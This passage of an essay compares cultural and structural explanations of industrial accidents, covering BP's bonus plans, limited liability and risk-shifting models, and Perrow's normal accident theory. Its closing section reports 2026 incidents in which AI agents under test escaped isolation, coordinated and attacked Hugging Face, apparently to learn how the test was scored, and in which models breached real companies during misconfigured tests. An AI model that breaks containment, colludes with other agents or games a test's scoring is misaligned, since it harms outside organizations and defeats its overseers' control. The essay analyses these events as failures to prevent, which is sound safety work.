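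It also raises the possibility that a company could get the same effect without the bonus if its leaders asked about process safety every week and thanked the people who improved it. Maslen and Hopkins's study can't settle this because it doesn't compare plants that pay for safety with similar plants that only praise it. It also relies on managers to describe their own motives. Some were uncomfortable with the idea that money might affect a safety decision and may have understated its influence.

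They propose that if companies keep using incentives for financial performance, those companies must also use them for safety, particularly for preventing major accidents. Multitask theory supports this, but it supports weaker financial incentives just as well. A company that finds it hard to design a good safety bonus could start by reducing the bonus tied to costs.

Research on ordinary workers also finds that recognition matters. Houette and Mueller-Hirth interviewed 41 people, from painters and deck crew to managers, at eight oil and gas sites that one company ran in Oman, Malaysia and Mexico. The interviewees valued symbolic recognition and signs that the company cared. But recognition was hard to separate from money. Migrant workers in the Middle East liked certificates because these would help them get their next job, and Mexican staff who feared that the site would soon be sold wanted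 training. A company employee was present on every site during the research, which may have discouraged criticism. The study did not test whether rewards improved safety.

### Evidence from larger numbers of workplaces

Two statistical studies of American companies examine financial pressure more broadly. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) compares injury rates at individual workplaces with their parent companies' success in meeting stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were higher when a company exactly met or narrowly beat its forecast than when it missed it or beat it comfortably. This pattern is consistent with managers cutting costs to reach a target when they are close to it. Caskey and Ozel also found that these companies had heavier workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The link between forecasts and injuries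 was weaker where unions were stronger.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell, and declined after its cash flow improved. The debt result alone would be weak evidence that debt causes injuries, because a badly run company might both borrow too much and injure its workers. Bad management is a less likely explanation for the cash flow results, particularly where cash flow changed because of events outside managers' control.

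Both studies give good reason to think that budgets and targets affect safety in ordinary companies as well as in those that have had a disaster. But they measure injuries, and Texas City shows that a company's injury rate can improve while the risk of an explosion grows. They also don't measure workers' attitudes, so they support the weak claim that structure contributes to accidents more than the strong claim that it determines culture.

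BP's other refineries are a problem for the strong claim. All five had the same owner and general bonus framework when the Baker Panel surveyed their staff in 2006. The share of employees who said their refinery encouraged people to raise process safety concerns ranged from 67% at Toledo, Ohio, to 95% at Cherry Point, Washington. At Cherry Point, 83% believed short-term financial goals did not compromise process safety, compared with 54% at Toledo.

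The panel explained Cherry Point's results partly by its small size, its remote location and a stable workforce whose members knew each other outside work, none of which BP arranged through pay or reporting lines. But Cherry Point also had a safety committee of 60 volunteers, who met for a full day each month and had $750,000 to spend. The refineries therefore differed in structure too, and the survey can't separate the effect of structure from that of local history.

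The Carson refinery in California is a more encouraging case for people who want to change structure. It had a poor safety culture for most of the 1990s under ARCO, which owned it before BP. After three serious incidents in 1998, the plant manager, Mike Hoffman, made it clear that anyone could report a danger without fear, and he got ARCO to pay for repairs. Many workers credited him with turning the refinery around. ARCO did not hold its plant managers responsible for financial performance, whereas BP made its plant managers directly responsible for profit and loss.

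Hoffman later became BP's head of refining worldwide, and held that post when BP's refining leadership asked Texas City for the 25% cut in the 2005 budget. He knew from experience that repairs and openness could rescue a refinery, yet the organization he led was asking a dangerous one to save money. This fits the view that people's jobs shape their priorities, but it is only one career, and he was now overseeing 23 refineries from London instead of one he could walk around.

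## Convex payoffs and limited liability

BP's bonus plan at Texas City rewarded managers for cutting costs but not for preventing explosions. Measuring safety better would not fix every bad incentive, because a manager who knew the exact chance of a disaster might still accept the risk if he shared in the gains and other people bore most of the losses.

Limited liability and convex payoffs can both have this effect. Limited liability is the legal rule that owners can lose no more than they invested, however large the harm. A convex payoff is a reward that rises with good outcomes but stops falling once outcomes are bad enough, so greater risk raises its expected value. The standard example is a stock option, which lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If a $100 share rises to $110, the option is worth $10. If the share falls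 to $50, or to zero, the executive doesn't use the option and loses nothing. Limited liability gives shares a similar payoff, since their value can't fall below zero whatever the company has done.

### A worked example

Suppose a company worth $100 million can launch a product. If all goes well, the company gains $10 million. With probability p, the product instead causes $2 billion of harm to the public. Assume that nobody else benefits from the product and that the company pays for the harm until its money runs out.

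For society as a whole, the launch is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 2,000

This holds when p is below 10/2,010, or about 0.5%. Other people's thresholds follow from the same calculation, with their own gains and losses put in:

threshold = gain / (gain + loss)

The shareholders also gain $10 million but can lose only $100 million, so they profit on average from the launch if the risk of failure is below 10/110, or about 9%. An executive with options to buy 1% of the shares at today's price gains $100,000 if the launch succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so she profits on average at any risk below 100%.

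At a risk of 5%, the launch on average costs society $90.5 million, earns the shareholders $4.5 million and earns the executive $95,000. She could be honest and well informed about the danger and still gain by launching.

Her threshold is lower if investors expect the launch. They will already have marked down the shares, so the company grants her options at a lower price and she could profit by cancelling. If investors fully expect the launch, the shares are worth 110(1 − p) million in total. Options on 1% of the company then earn her an average of 1% of 110p(1 − p) million if she launches, and 1% of (110p − 10) million if she cancels. She earns more by launching as long as 110p² is less than 10, which means a risk of up to about 30%.

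### Risk-shifting

Economists call this behavior risk-shifting. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) considers an owner who borrows money and then chooses between two investments with the same expected value. If he takes the riskier one, he keeps the larger gains when it succeeds, while the lenders bear much of the larger loss when it fails. Lenders can partly protect themselves by charging more interest or writing restrictions into the loan. People who live near a refinery usually have no contract with its owners, so they can't do either.

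Banks are an extreme case because they borrow so much. During the financial crisis, the law professor Lucian Bebchuk gave a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives the example of a bank with $100 of assets (Bebchuk, 2009, *Written Testimony*). Depositors supply $90 of the funding, bondholders $4, and a holding company the remaining $6. The holding company has borrowed $2 of its $6, so its shareholders have only $4 at stake.

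Suppose the bank can make a bet with an equal chance of losing $20 or gaining an amount X. On average, the bet benefits everyone together only if X is more than $20, but it benefits the shareholders if X is more than $4. In the paper attached to his testimony, Bebchuk and Holger Spamann calculated that a manager with options would always take the bet if X were above $1.34, even if investors fully expected the manager to take it.

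Losses can make the incentive stronger. If the bank's assets fall to $85, it owes its depositors more than it has, and a sure gain of $5 would still leave the shareholders with nothing. They would prefer a 10% chance of gaining $15, even though the average gain is only $1.50. Stock options can have the same effect in a solvent company. Bank of America had granted its executives options to buy shares at prices between $42.70 and $53.85, but by June 2009 its shares stood at $11.21. The share price had to roughly quadruple before the executives could profit from exercising those options, so a modest rise was worth little to them.

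Likewise, if the company's value falls from $100 million to $20 million before it decides whether to launch the product, its shareholders' threshold rises from 9% to 33%. A struggling company may therefore have the strongest financial reason to risk other people's safety.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone who can't pay the damages he owes "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this leads to two mistakes. A company may enter a business it should stay out of, and it may then take too little care. In one of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on safety.

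In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and ℓ is the harm. The socially optimal spending on care minimizes x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral company that must pay for any accident, but whose assets y are less than ℓ, minimizes x + p(x)y instead, so it spends too little on care.

Suppose p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), with money in millions of dollars, and an accident would do $2 billion of harm. Spending $13.1 million on care would be best for society and would cut the risk from 10% to 0.7%. A company with $100 million would spend only $2.2 million on care, leaving the risk at 3.2%. A company with $10 million or less would spend nothing on care.

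This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. That gives it a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care removes its liability. In the same example, owning $500 million, a quarter of the cost of an accident, would be enough for a company to take the full $13.1 million of care under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, it would need $2 billion. But a negligence rule works this well only if a court can tell how much care was proper, which may be difficult with a new technology.

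### How the remedies change the thresholds

Most remedies work by increasing what the decision-maker stands to lose. The table applies several to the product launch. In each row, investors don't expect the launch, and the executive starts with options on 1% of the company unless otherwise noted.

| Change | Shareholders launch at risks up to | Executive launches at risks up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 100% |
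| Executive loses $500,000 of deferred pay after a disaster | 9% | 17% |
| The same, plus a $500,000 clawback | 9% | 9% |
| Executive holds 1% of shares and bonds instead of options | 9% | 5% |
| Owners must pay a further $100 million | 5% | 100% |
| Full insurance, with a premium that matches the risk | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Full insurance, with a flat premium of $5 million | 50% | 100% |

Deferred pay helps only if the executive has something to lose. Making her wait five years to exercise her options doesn't change her threshold, because the worst they can be worth is still nothing. Waiting matters more for an executive paid in shares. If the harm takes three years to appear and he can sell after one, he can take the gain and leave the loss to someone else. Bebchuk therefore proposed letting executives sell only a fifth of their shares in each of the five years after earning them, but opposed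 making them wait until retirement, since those with the most to cash in would then have the strongest reason to leave.

A clawback takes back pay that the executive has already received. The case for clawbacks, as the Cato Institute's overview of pay proposals explains it, is that executives collect large bonuses in good years and small bonuses or none in bad ones, so they never share in the losses. In the example, the executive receives 1% of the gain, so to share society's threshold she would also have to bear 1% of the harm, which is $20 million in a disaster. Few executives could pay that much for a $100,000 gain. The company could instead reduce her gain by paying her a flat salary, but she would then have little reason to launch even useful products.

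Debt-like pay depends on how lenders fare as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Spamann (2009), in *Reducing Incentives for Risk-Taking*, suggested paying bankers a fixed percentage of the combined value of the bank's ordinary shares, preferred shares and bonds. The table assumes that the company has also borrowed $100 million and that a disaster would wipe out the lenders too. The executive then gains $100,000 from success and loses $2 million from failure. Bebchuk and Spamann also considered subtracting any government payments to support the bank, which would make executives care about taxpayers' losses. But in a disaster this large, the subtraction would have no effect because the executive's holding would already be worthless.

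Making shareholders pay more affects them directly, but it affects the executive only if they respond by changing her pay or stopping the launch. Shavell discusses holding a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which also makes owners pay and helps to the extent that the parent has money and can control the subsidiary. He also considers prison, which could deter executives who have little money at stake but is costly for society.

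Insurance is the only change in the table that brings both thresholds down to society's. If the insurer knows the risk, it charges $2 billion × p for full cover. At a risk of 1%, the premium would be $20 million, twice the profit from the product, so even the executive's options would lose their appeal. One argument for making insurance compulsory is that a company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily, because most of the premium covers losses it would otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 insures against $100,000 of damages, and seven-tenths of his premium covers losses he couldn't have paid himself.

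If the insurer can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, however, compulsory insurance may do more harm than good. With a flat premium of $5 million, the shareholders gain $5 million if the launch succeeds and lose only the premium if it fails, so they would accept a risk of up to 50%, compared with 9% without insurance. Shavell makes the same point about a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. It may skip safety inspections and staff training if these don't affect the premium, whereas without insurance it would have its own $200 million at risk.

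Regulators could also require companies to have enough money to pay for an accident before they do anything dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this may exclude companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A company whose chemical plant causes expected losses of $100,000 a year might be willing to pay that amount but not have the several million dollars a rare accident could cost.

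### Tests on executives and owners

It is hard to test whether options make executives take risks, because a company may grant more options when it already wants bolder decisions. In *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) avoided this problem by using the timing of grants to chief executives of large and medium-sized American companies between 1992 and 2010.

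Some boards fixed the dollar value of the yearly grant for a cycle, most often two years, and then usually raised it. Shue and Townsend used the length of a chief executive's previous cycle to predict when the next increase was due. Grants rose by about 15% more in the predicted years than in others. Their second test used boards that fixed the number of options instead. When share prices rose across an industry, these grants became more valuable without any effort by the executive, while grants with a fixed dollar value did not.

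In both tests, a 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's share price by 2.8% to 4.2%. When a new cycle was due but the grant did not increase, risk did not rise significantly, which makes it less likely that something else about those years explains the result. The effect was three to five times larger when new options made up a large part of the executive's total options.

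Volatile shares are very different from a dangerous product, and the study did not measure accidents. Nearly half of the extra volatility came from more borrowing, and the study found no clear effect on investment. But borrowing can affect safety indirectly. If the company in the example borrowed $50 million and paid it out to its shareholders, they would have only $50 million left to lose, and their threshold would rise from 9% to 17%.

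Studies of owners' and managers' liability address harm more directly. In a 2021 paper, Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in 19th-century New England, where new marital property laws gave some newly married men more protection from their banks' creditors. Banks whose managers had married after the laws changed borrowed more and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The timing of a wedding probably had little to do with a man's plans for his bank, so this is a reasonably good test of liability's effect, although the men who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age.

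Also in 2021, Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a U.S. Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Those subsidiaries then released more toxic waste. Akey and Appel's evidence suggested that the increase came from less investment in pollution control rather than more production. This is close to what Shavell's model predicts about care, and it concerns harm to outsiders, which share prices and bank failures don't measure directly.

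The evidence from the 2008 financial crisis is less favorable. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis. The executives also lost a great deal of money on their own shares, which suggests that many had not expected the crisis.

The example would predict part of this result. Shareholders accept a risk 18 times higher than society's threshold, so there is little reason to expect an executive who thinks like a shareholder to be safe. In *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, Bebchuk and Spamann (2009) criticized the U.S. government on these grounds for trying to tie bankers' pay more closely to shareholders' interests. Giving shareholders a vote on pay has the same weakness.

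The executives' losses are also weaker evidence than they seem. Bebchuk gives the example of a roulette bet on black that pays four times the stake. A fairly cautious person might take the bet and lose everything, but that wouldn't show that the high payout had no influence. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) also examined executive pay at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers from 2000 to 2008 and rejected the common belief that the firms' collapse had largely wiped out their top executives' wealth.

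Someone who underestimates a risk can make a bad bet even with good incentives. If a chief executive believes that a product has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster when the real chance is 5%, she will launch it even if she bears her full share of the harm. Changing her pay would help only if it led her to investigate the risk more carefully or listen to people who thought it was higher.

### Executives with a lot to lose

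The example assumes the executive cares only about how much money she makes on average. But executives often hold much of their wealth in their company's shares, and they could also lose their jobs and reputations in a disaster. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they may be more willing to gamble than executives are.

Options can also make an executive more cautious because they tie more of her wealth to the share price, an argument Shue and Townsend cite from the economist Stephen Ross. They measured the net effect of this caution and the attraction of the one-sided payoff, and found that the attraction was stronger on average. Bebchuk and Spamann add that companies increased pay in stock and options partly to overcome executives' preference for a quiet life.

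Suppose the executive in the example would lose a career worth $2 million to her. She would then launch at any risk below 0.1/2.1, or about 5%. A strong dislike of risk would lower this threshold further, possibly to society's. But her caution depends on what would happen to her, which may have little to do with how many other people get hurt. If the company could survive the scandal, or if nobody could trace the harm to its product, she might keep her career. She might also turn down a risk that could bankrupt the company without harming anyone outside it.

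### Catastrophes that would kill the decision-maker

Some people fear that advanced AI could kill most or all of humanity. The head of an AI developer would die too, and limited liability would not protect him from that. This might seem to give him every reason to be as careful as the rest of us would want.

A developer who would himself die in a catastrophe would be more careful than someone with nothing to lose, but he would also gain more from success than most people. Suppose success would bring him so much money, fame or power that he would accept a 1% chance of death to get it. An average member of the public would also benefit from the technology, but would accept only a 0.01% chance of death for it. Even if both value their own lives equally, the developer would accept a risk about 100 times higher because he would gain much more from success.

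This assumes that he cares only about himself. If he also cares about other people, his threshold moves toward theirs. But if he believes that the technology will save many lives, concern for others could make him more willing to launch.

Competition may raise his threshold further. Suppose that if he held back, a rival would have a 90% chance of launching an equally dangerous system and taking the rewards. Holding back would then avoid only a tenth of the risk, so he would be willing to launch at a risk of up to 9%. His rival could make the same calculation, even if both would prefer that neither launched.

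Ordinary liability can't do much about this, because after such a catastrophe there might be no court to award damages and no one to receive them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the larger risk while they still could. But a very dangerous system might not cause a smaller harm first.

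Private insurance has a similar limit, because insurers can go bankrupt too. If an insurer in the earlier example had only $500 million, it would have no reason to charge for harm beyond that amount. The shareholders would then accept a risk of up to 1.7%, more than three times society's threshold. If a catastrophe would leave nobody alive to file a claim, an insurer would have no reason to charge for any of the harm.

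In 2024, Cristian Trout drew on how nuclear power is insured to argue for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes. For risks that no private insurer can cover, he proposed that developers pay the government a fee based on experts' estimates of the danger. Because the fee is due before anything goes wrong, it could influence a developer even if a catastrophe would leave nobody to make a claim.

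The outcome would then depend on the risk estimates, and insurers and governments have no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on. If the government covered the full $2 billion in the earlier example but its experts estimated the risk at a tenth of its true level, the shareholders would go ahead even if the true risk were as high as 4.8%.

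## Normal accident theory and its case against cultural remedies

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, people who want to prevent a disaster can't work out how. Liability, insurance and better bonus plans all depend on their being able to. Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and then, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), called the accident a "normal accident". He meant that the design of a complex, tightly coupled system makes such an accident inevitable in the long run, even if it is rare. His theory is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent these accidents through better attitudes, and also for anyone who hopes to do it through better organizational design.

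### Three Mile Island

The accident probably began when a faulty valve let water into equipment where it didn't belong. A relief valve then stuck open, and coolant escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve was closed, because it showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, which holds the fuel. They saw pressure rising in the pressurizer, a vessel connected to the reactor, and feared that it would fill up, which can cause serious damage. So they cut back the emergency pumps just when the core needed more water, and the core overheated.

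Each of these failures was ordinary. Relief valves of this kind had failed at least 11 times at other plants. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and operators expected to find one or two in the wrong position now and then. Perrow thought the accident became serious because of how the failures combined, which he traced to two properties of the plant.

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow describes two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if events follow one another fast and nobody can pause the process or isolate the part that failed. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas two designs by other firms allowed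 15 and 30 minutes.

There are too many possible combinations of failures for anyone to rehearse them all. In a plant with 1,000 valves, there are 499,500 ways for two to be in the wrong position and about 166 million ways for three. Most would do no harm, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that would. When Perrow wrote, the industry trained operators only for accidents that the designers had anticipated, and these generally had one main cause.

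Better communication is one apparent remedy. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same valve failure and had also cut back the emergency pumps. Their reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo circulated within the company for 19 months, and the warning went out only after the Three Mile Island accident.

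The presidential commission saw a failure of communication, but Perrow thought the company had given the memo a low priority, which looked wrong only in hindsight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission alone received about 2,000 reports of safety events a year. Operators who got the warning would still have had to recognize that they were facing the kind of accident it described. The new instructions also proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the experts revised them to be closer to the old ones.

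Yet an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had foreseen this accident and described the sequence in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977. So Perrow's evidence supports a narrower claim than "unanticipated" suggests. The operators couldn't recognize the accident in time, and the organizations around them couldn't easily tell in advance which of thousands of warnings mattered.

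### Redesign or abandonment

If Perrow is right, good attitudes can't remove the risk, because conscientious operators will still act on what their instruments seem to show. Good management can't remove it either, because managers can't list every combination of failures or give operators more time. Additional safety devices may even increase the risk, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

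The remedy is to redesign the system or do without it. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) recommends building systems from modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. American banking was once partly modular, because after the Great Depression the law kept commercial and investment banking apart. From 1999, one firm could do both. Perrow thought that existing nuclear plants couldn't be divided into modules and that their owners should abandon them.

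Perrow's case against cultural remedies applies only to some accidents. He thought training, regulation and liability help with accidents that have one ordinary cause, and with risks that managers knowingly take to save money. For example, he wanted each propane truck in a city to carry enough insurance to pay for the buildings it might blow up.

Perrow's remedy is structural, but he means the structure of a technology, its parts and the connections between them, whereas Ted Baker and Hopkins mean the structure of an organization. A company can change all its reporting lines without changing a plant's layout, so evidence that the layout caused an accident doesn't show that reporting lines shape attitudes.

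The two kinds of structure affect each other, though, because organizations choose their technology and how to run it. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was especially critical because Babcock & Wilcox had designed its reactors to keep running when the turbine shut down, which saved its customers money. After the accident, the company had the reactors shut down whenever the turbine did.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow gives another example, the tanker *Torrey Canyon*. Its captain took a short cut through the Scilly Islands because he would have to wait five days if he missed the tide. The ship went through at full speed, hit the rocks and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow argues that pressure to deliver had brought the ship closer to hazards and used up its slack. Incentives can thus tighten a system's coupling, and they may matter most while its designers can still choose a slower or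 simpler system.

### Central control or local discretion

Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should have authority during a crisis. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time for discussion and staff have to follow prepared orders at once. In a complex system, nobody has prepared orders for the problem, so the people closest to it need the freedom to diagnose it and perhaps to ignore the manual.

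| Type of system | Some of Perrow's examples | Authority that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, loosely coupled | Post offices, most manufacturing | Central or local |
| Predictable, tightly coupled | Dams, railways | Central |
| Complex, loosely coupled | Universities, research firms | Local |
| Complex, tightly coupled | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions | Central and local at once |

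Perrow and his colleagues went over the last case repeatedly but, he wrote, "could not find a way to have both". At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators used their judgment about the emergency pumps and made things worse. Experts then replaced that judgment with a firmer instruction, which turned out to be wrong for another plant.

This is a reason to doubt that reorganization is enough. Moving authority to headquarters makes the response faster and more uniform but less suited to surprises, and moving it to the control room does the opposite. Perrow feared that societies with many dangerous systems would settle for highly centralized, authoritarian organizations. But his dilemma concerns only who decides in an emergency. A company could still change how it pays the people who choose the design, or how much it spends on repairs.

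### High reliability organizations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other American researchers thought Perrow was too gloomy. They studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and concluded that some organizations, which they called high reliability organizations, do dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. According to political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the Understanding Society blog post *High reliability organizations*, these researchers' basic assumption is that a well-designed organization can make up for human weaknesses, not that people are perfectly rational.

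According to these researchers, leaders in such organizations make safety a high priority, and everyone agrees on it. Several people check the same thing, and staff learn from simulations and near misses. A strong shared culture also helps with Perrow's dilemma. The organization trains its members so thoroughly that they respond alike when they act on their own, so authority can be local without responses becoming haphazard. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. This is a serious argument for culture, because Perrow thought no organization chart could combine local authority with consistent responses.

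The evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues object that these systems aren't complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. The researchers visited carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. Dulac and colleagues also point out that the sailor can only stop a landing, which is a simple decision and usually a safe one. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, stopping the reactor didn't end the danger, because the core still needed cooling.

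In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow credits better organization as well as technology with making air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. This supports redesigning systems rather than changing attitudes as a way to prevent accidents. But dividing airspace among controllers is a way of organizing work, so reorganization can sometimes change the properties that Perrow thought made accidents inevitable.

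### Sagan and nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories on the handling of American nuclear weapons. No weapon has ever detonated by accident, which seems to support the reliability researchers, but Sagan found a long series of alarming near misses. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) says that readers can take these as evidence of either luck or a robust system.

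A false alarm that Perrow describes shows how both readings are possible. Equipment at the North American air defense headquarters continually sent command posts test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with the number of missiles set at zero. A 46-cent computer chip failed and changed the zero to a 2. Bomber crews started their engines, and the same thing happened three days later.

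The alarm was recognizably false because neither satellites nor radar had detected a launch, and the second time it took less than three minutes to establish this. On the reliability view, the independent checks worked as intended. On Perrow's view, a cheap part had exposed an unnoticed connection between a routine test and preparations for nuclear war, and the headquarters could not even see what messages it was sending. Both readings fit the incident because the theories differ on how likely the remaining checks were to fail, which a near miss doesn't reveal.

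Sagan also brought in organizational politics. Groups have their own interests and may hide failures or favor explanations that protect them. Perrow welcomed this addition and said he should have given group interests more attention.

### Power and interests

Like Silbey, Perrow objects that cultural explanations hide who made the decisions. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote in *Normal Accidents*, while disputing the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He complained that people who want to reconcile efficiency with safety and culture rarely ask how much efficiency should count in a risky system, or who has the power to impose it. He suggested that miners' risk-taking, macho culture had probably developed to make sense of inhuman work. On that view, a campaign against machismo would not remove its cause.

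Interests also affect what investigators find. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, quote a 1984 passage by Perrow on why inquiries so often stop at the operator. Blaming the design would mean expensive shutdowns and alterations, and blaming management would threaten the people in charge. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators for cutting back the pumps, although some of its own experts had shared the operators' fear of filling the pressurizer.

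Better evidence comes from a dissertation by Leo Tasca, one of Perrow's students, on four ship collisions. In each case, government investigators neglected or ignored the factors that would make the shipowners liable, but the victims then won in court by producing evidence of those factors. Four cases is a small sample, but each lets us compare two inquiries into the same accident.

The argument from power conflicts with the argument from complexity. If powerful people caused an accident by ignoring a danger, then changing their incentives or giving someone else a veto might have prevented it. If the accident was normal in Perrow's sense, neither would have been enough. In 2012, Perrow reserved the term for accidents in which everyone had tried very hard to be safe. That excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl, Fukushima and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, all of which he attributed to management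 failures that complexity had made worse. His writings therefore support organizational remedies more than his theory alone would suggest.

His test is hard to apply, though. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, presented the Fukushima disaster as the kind of disaster that normal accidents produce. He excluded it from that category a year later, after the plant's owner admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He was right to change his mind, but an accident may then count as normal only because nobody has yet uncovered the neglect behind it.

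Three Mile Island might fail the test of "trying very hard." Two weeks before the accident, workers had taken three backup pumps out of service and left them out, in violation of federal rules. Perrow anticipated this objection, saying that such conditions were fairly normal in complex plants. If he is right, "trying very hard" is a low standard, and some of the disasters he excluded might meet it too.

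### Leveson's criticism of Perrow

Leveson and her colleagues accept that complexity and coupling make systems more dangerous. But they think Perrow went too far by treating redundancy, the use of duplicate or backup parts, as the only way engineers can add safety. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design or fit a lock that prevents an unsafe action. They can limit the harm from a disaster without foreseeing every cause, just as a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody knows what might sink it.

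Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow classified whole industries, although two plants in the same industry may have very different designs. In a passage they quote, he admitted that he might have inferred complexity and coupling partly from how often accidents happened. If so, the theory would be explaining accident rates with classifications partly based on those rates.

Some of their counterexamples are less convincing. They count refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow's chart places among the safer systems, but the chart lists chemical plants separately, alongside nuclear plants. They mention that mining is very dangerous, but Perrow denied that the mining accidents he described were normal accidents. He also insisted that "normal" does not describe how often accidents happen. This protects the theory from their figures, but makes it hard to say what figures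 would count against it.

Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers begin with a rule that the system must never break, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then ask how each level, from the machine to the regulator, enforces that rule and detects when enforcement is failing. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the ministries responsible. Restoring that flow of information would not have required foreseeing the exact chain of events.

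Dulac and colleagues count shared values among the things that control behavior, and they think changing the organizational context can change a safety culture, so they are closer to Hopkins than to Perrow. But their method works only if someone with authority acts on the analysis, and they concede that engineers can't decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August, after an independent investigation, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

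Models from several developers also reached real companies during misconfigured tests. Several of these tests ran through the same contractor. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations in tests dating back to April.

The misconfigured tests look like ordinary neglect, since anyone who sets up a hacking test can foresee what might happen if it is connected to real systems. The closest example in Perrow is the pair of valves that workers at Three Mile Island left closed after a routine check. Such slips will happen, but a second check can catch many of them. Relying on one contractor also risks a common-mode failure, in which a single fault defeats safeguards meant to be independent. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. A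 contractor's mistake could likewise affect all the developers that use it.

The Hugging Face attack is a better candidate for a normal accident. Studying one agent may not be enough to predict what hundreds will do once they can share information, and the agents can act faster than people can follow. In his chart, Perrow places research firms among complex but loosely coupled organizations, which usually have time to understand a failure before it spreads. An AI developer has less time to do this when its agents can act on outside systems.

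But even if nobody could have predicted the agents' plan, the danger was foreseeable, since the purpose of isolating agents is to prevent contact. In Leveson's terms, OpenAI knew the rule, but its controls failed to enforce it. Whether the attack passes Perrow's test depends on how hard OpenAI tried to make the isolation work. The number of agents involved doesn't show how hard it tried, because careful checks can fail too.

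The timing recalls Davis-Besse. The attack was on 11–13 July, more than two weeks before Anthropic disclosed the earlier breaches, so they could not serve as a public warning to OpenAI. Perrow doubted that more warnings would help people who already had too many, but this one would have carried a short lesson, to make sure that the test can't reach anyone outside it.

Both companies paused some of their training or testing afterwards. Perrow would favor lasting changes to the tests, such as running fewer agents together and not connecting them to outside systems. He would have developers abandon any test they couldn't make safe this way. Urging engineers to be vigilant would do little about unexpected cooperation among hundreds of agents. It might help with a misconfigured test, if the engineer who spotted the mistake had the time to investigate and the authority to stop the test.

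## Migration toward the limit of safe operation

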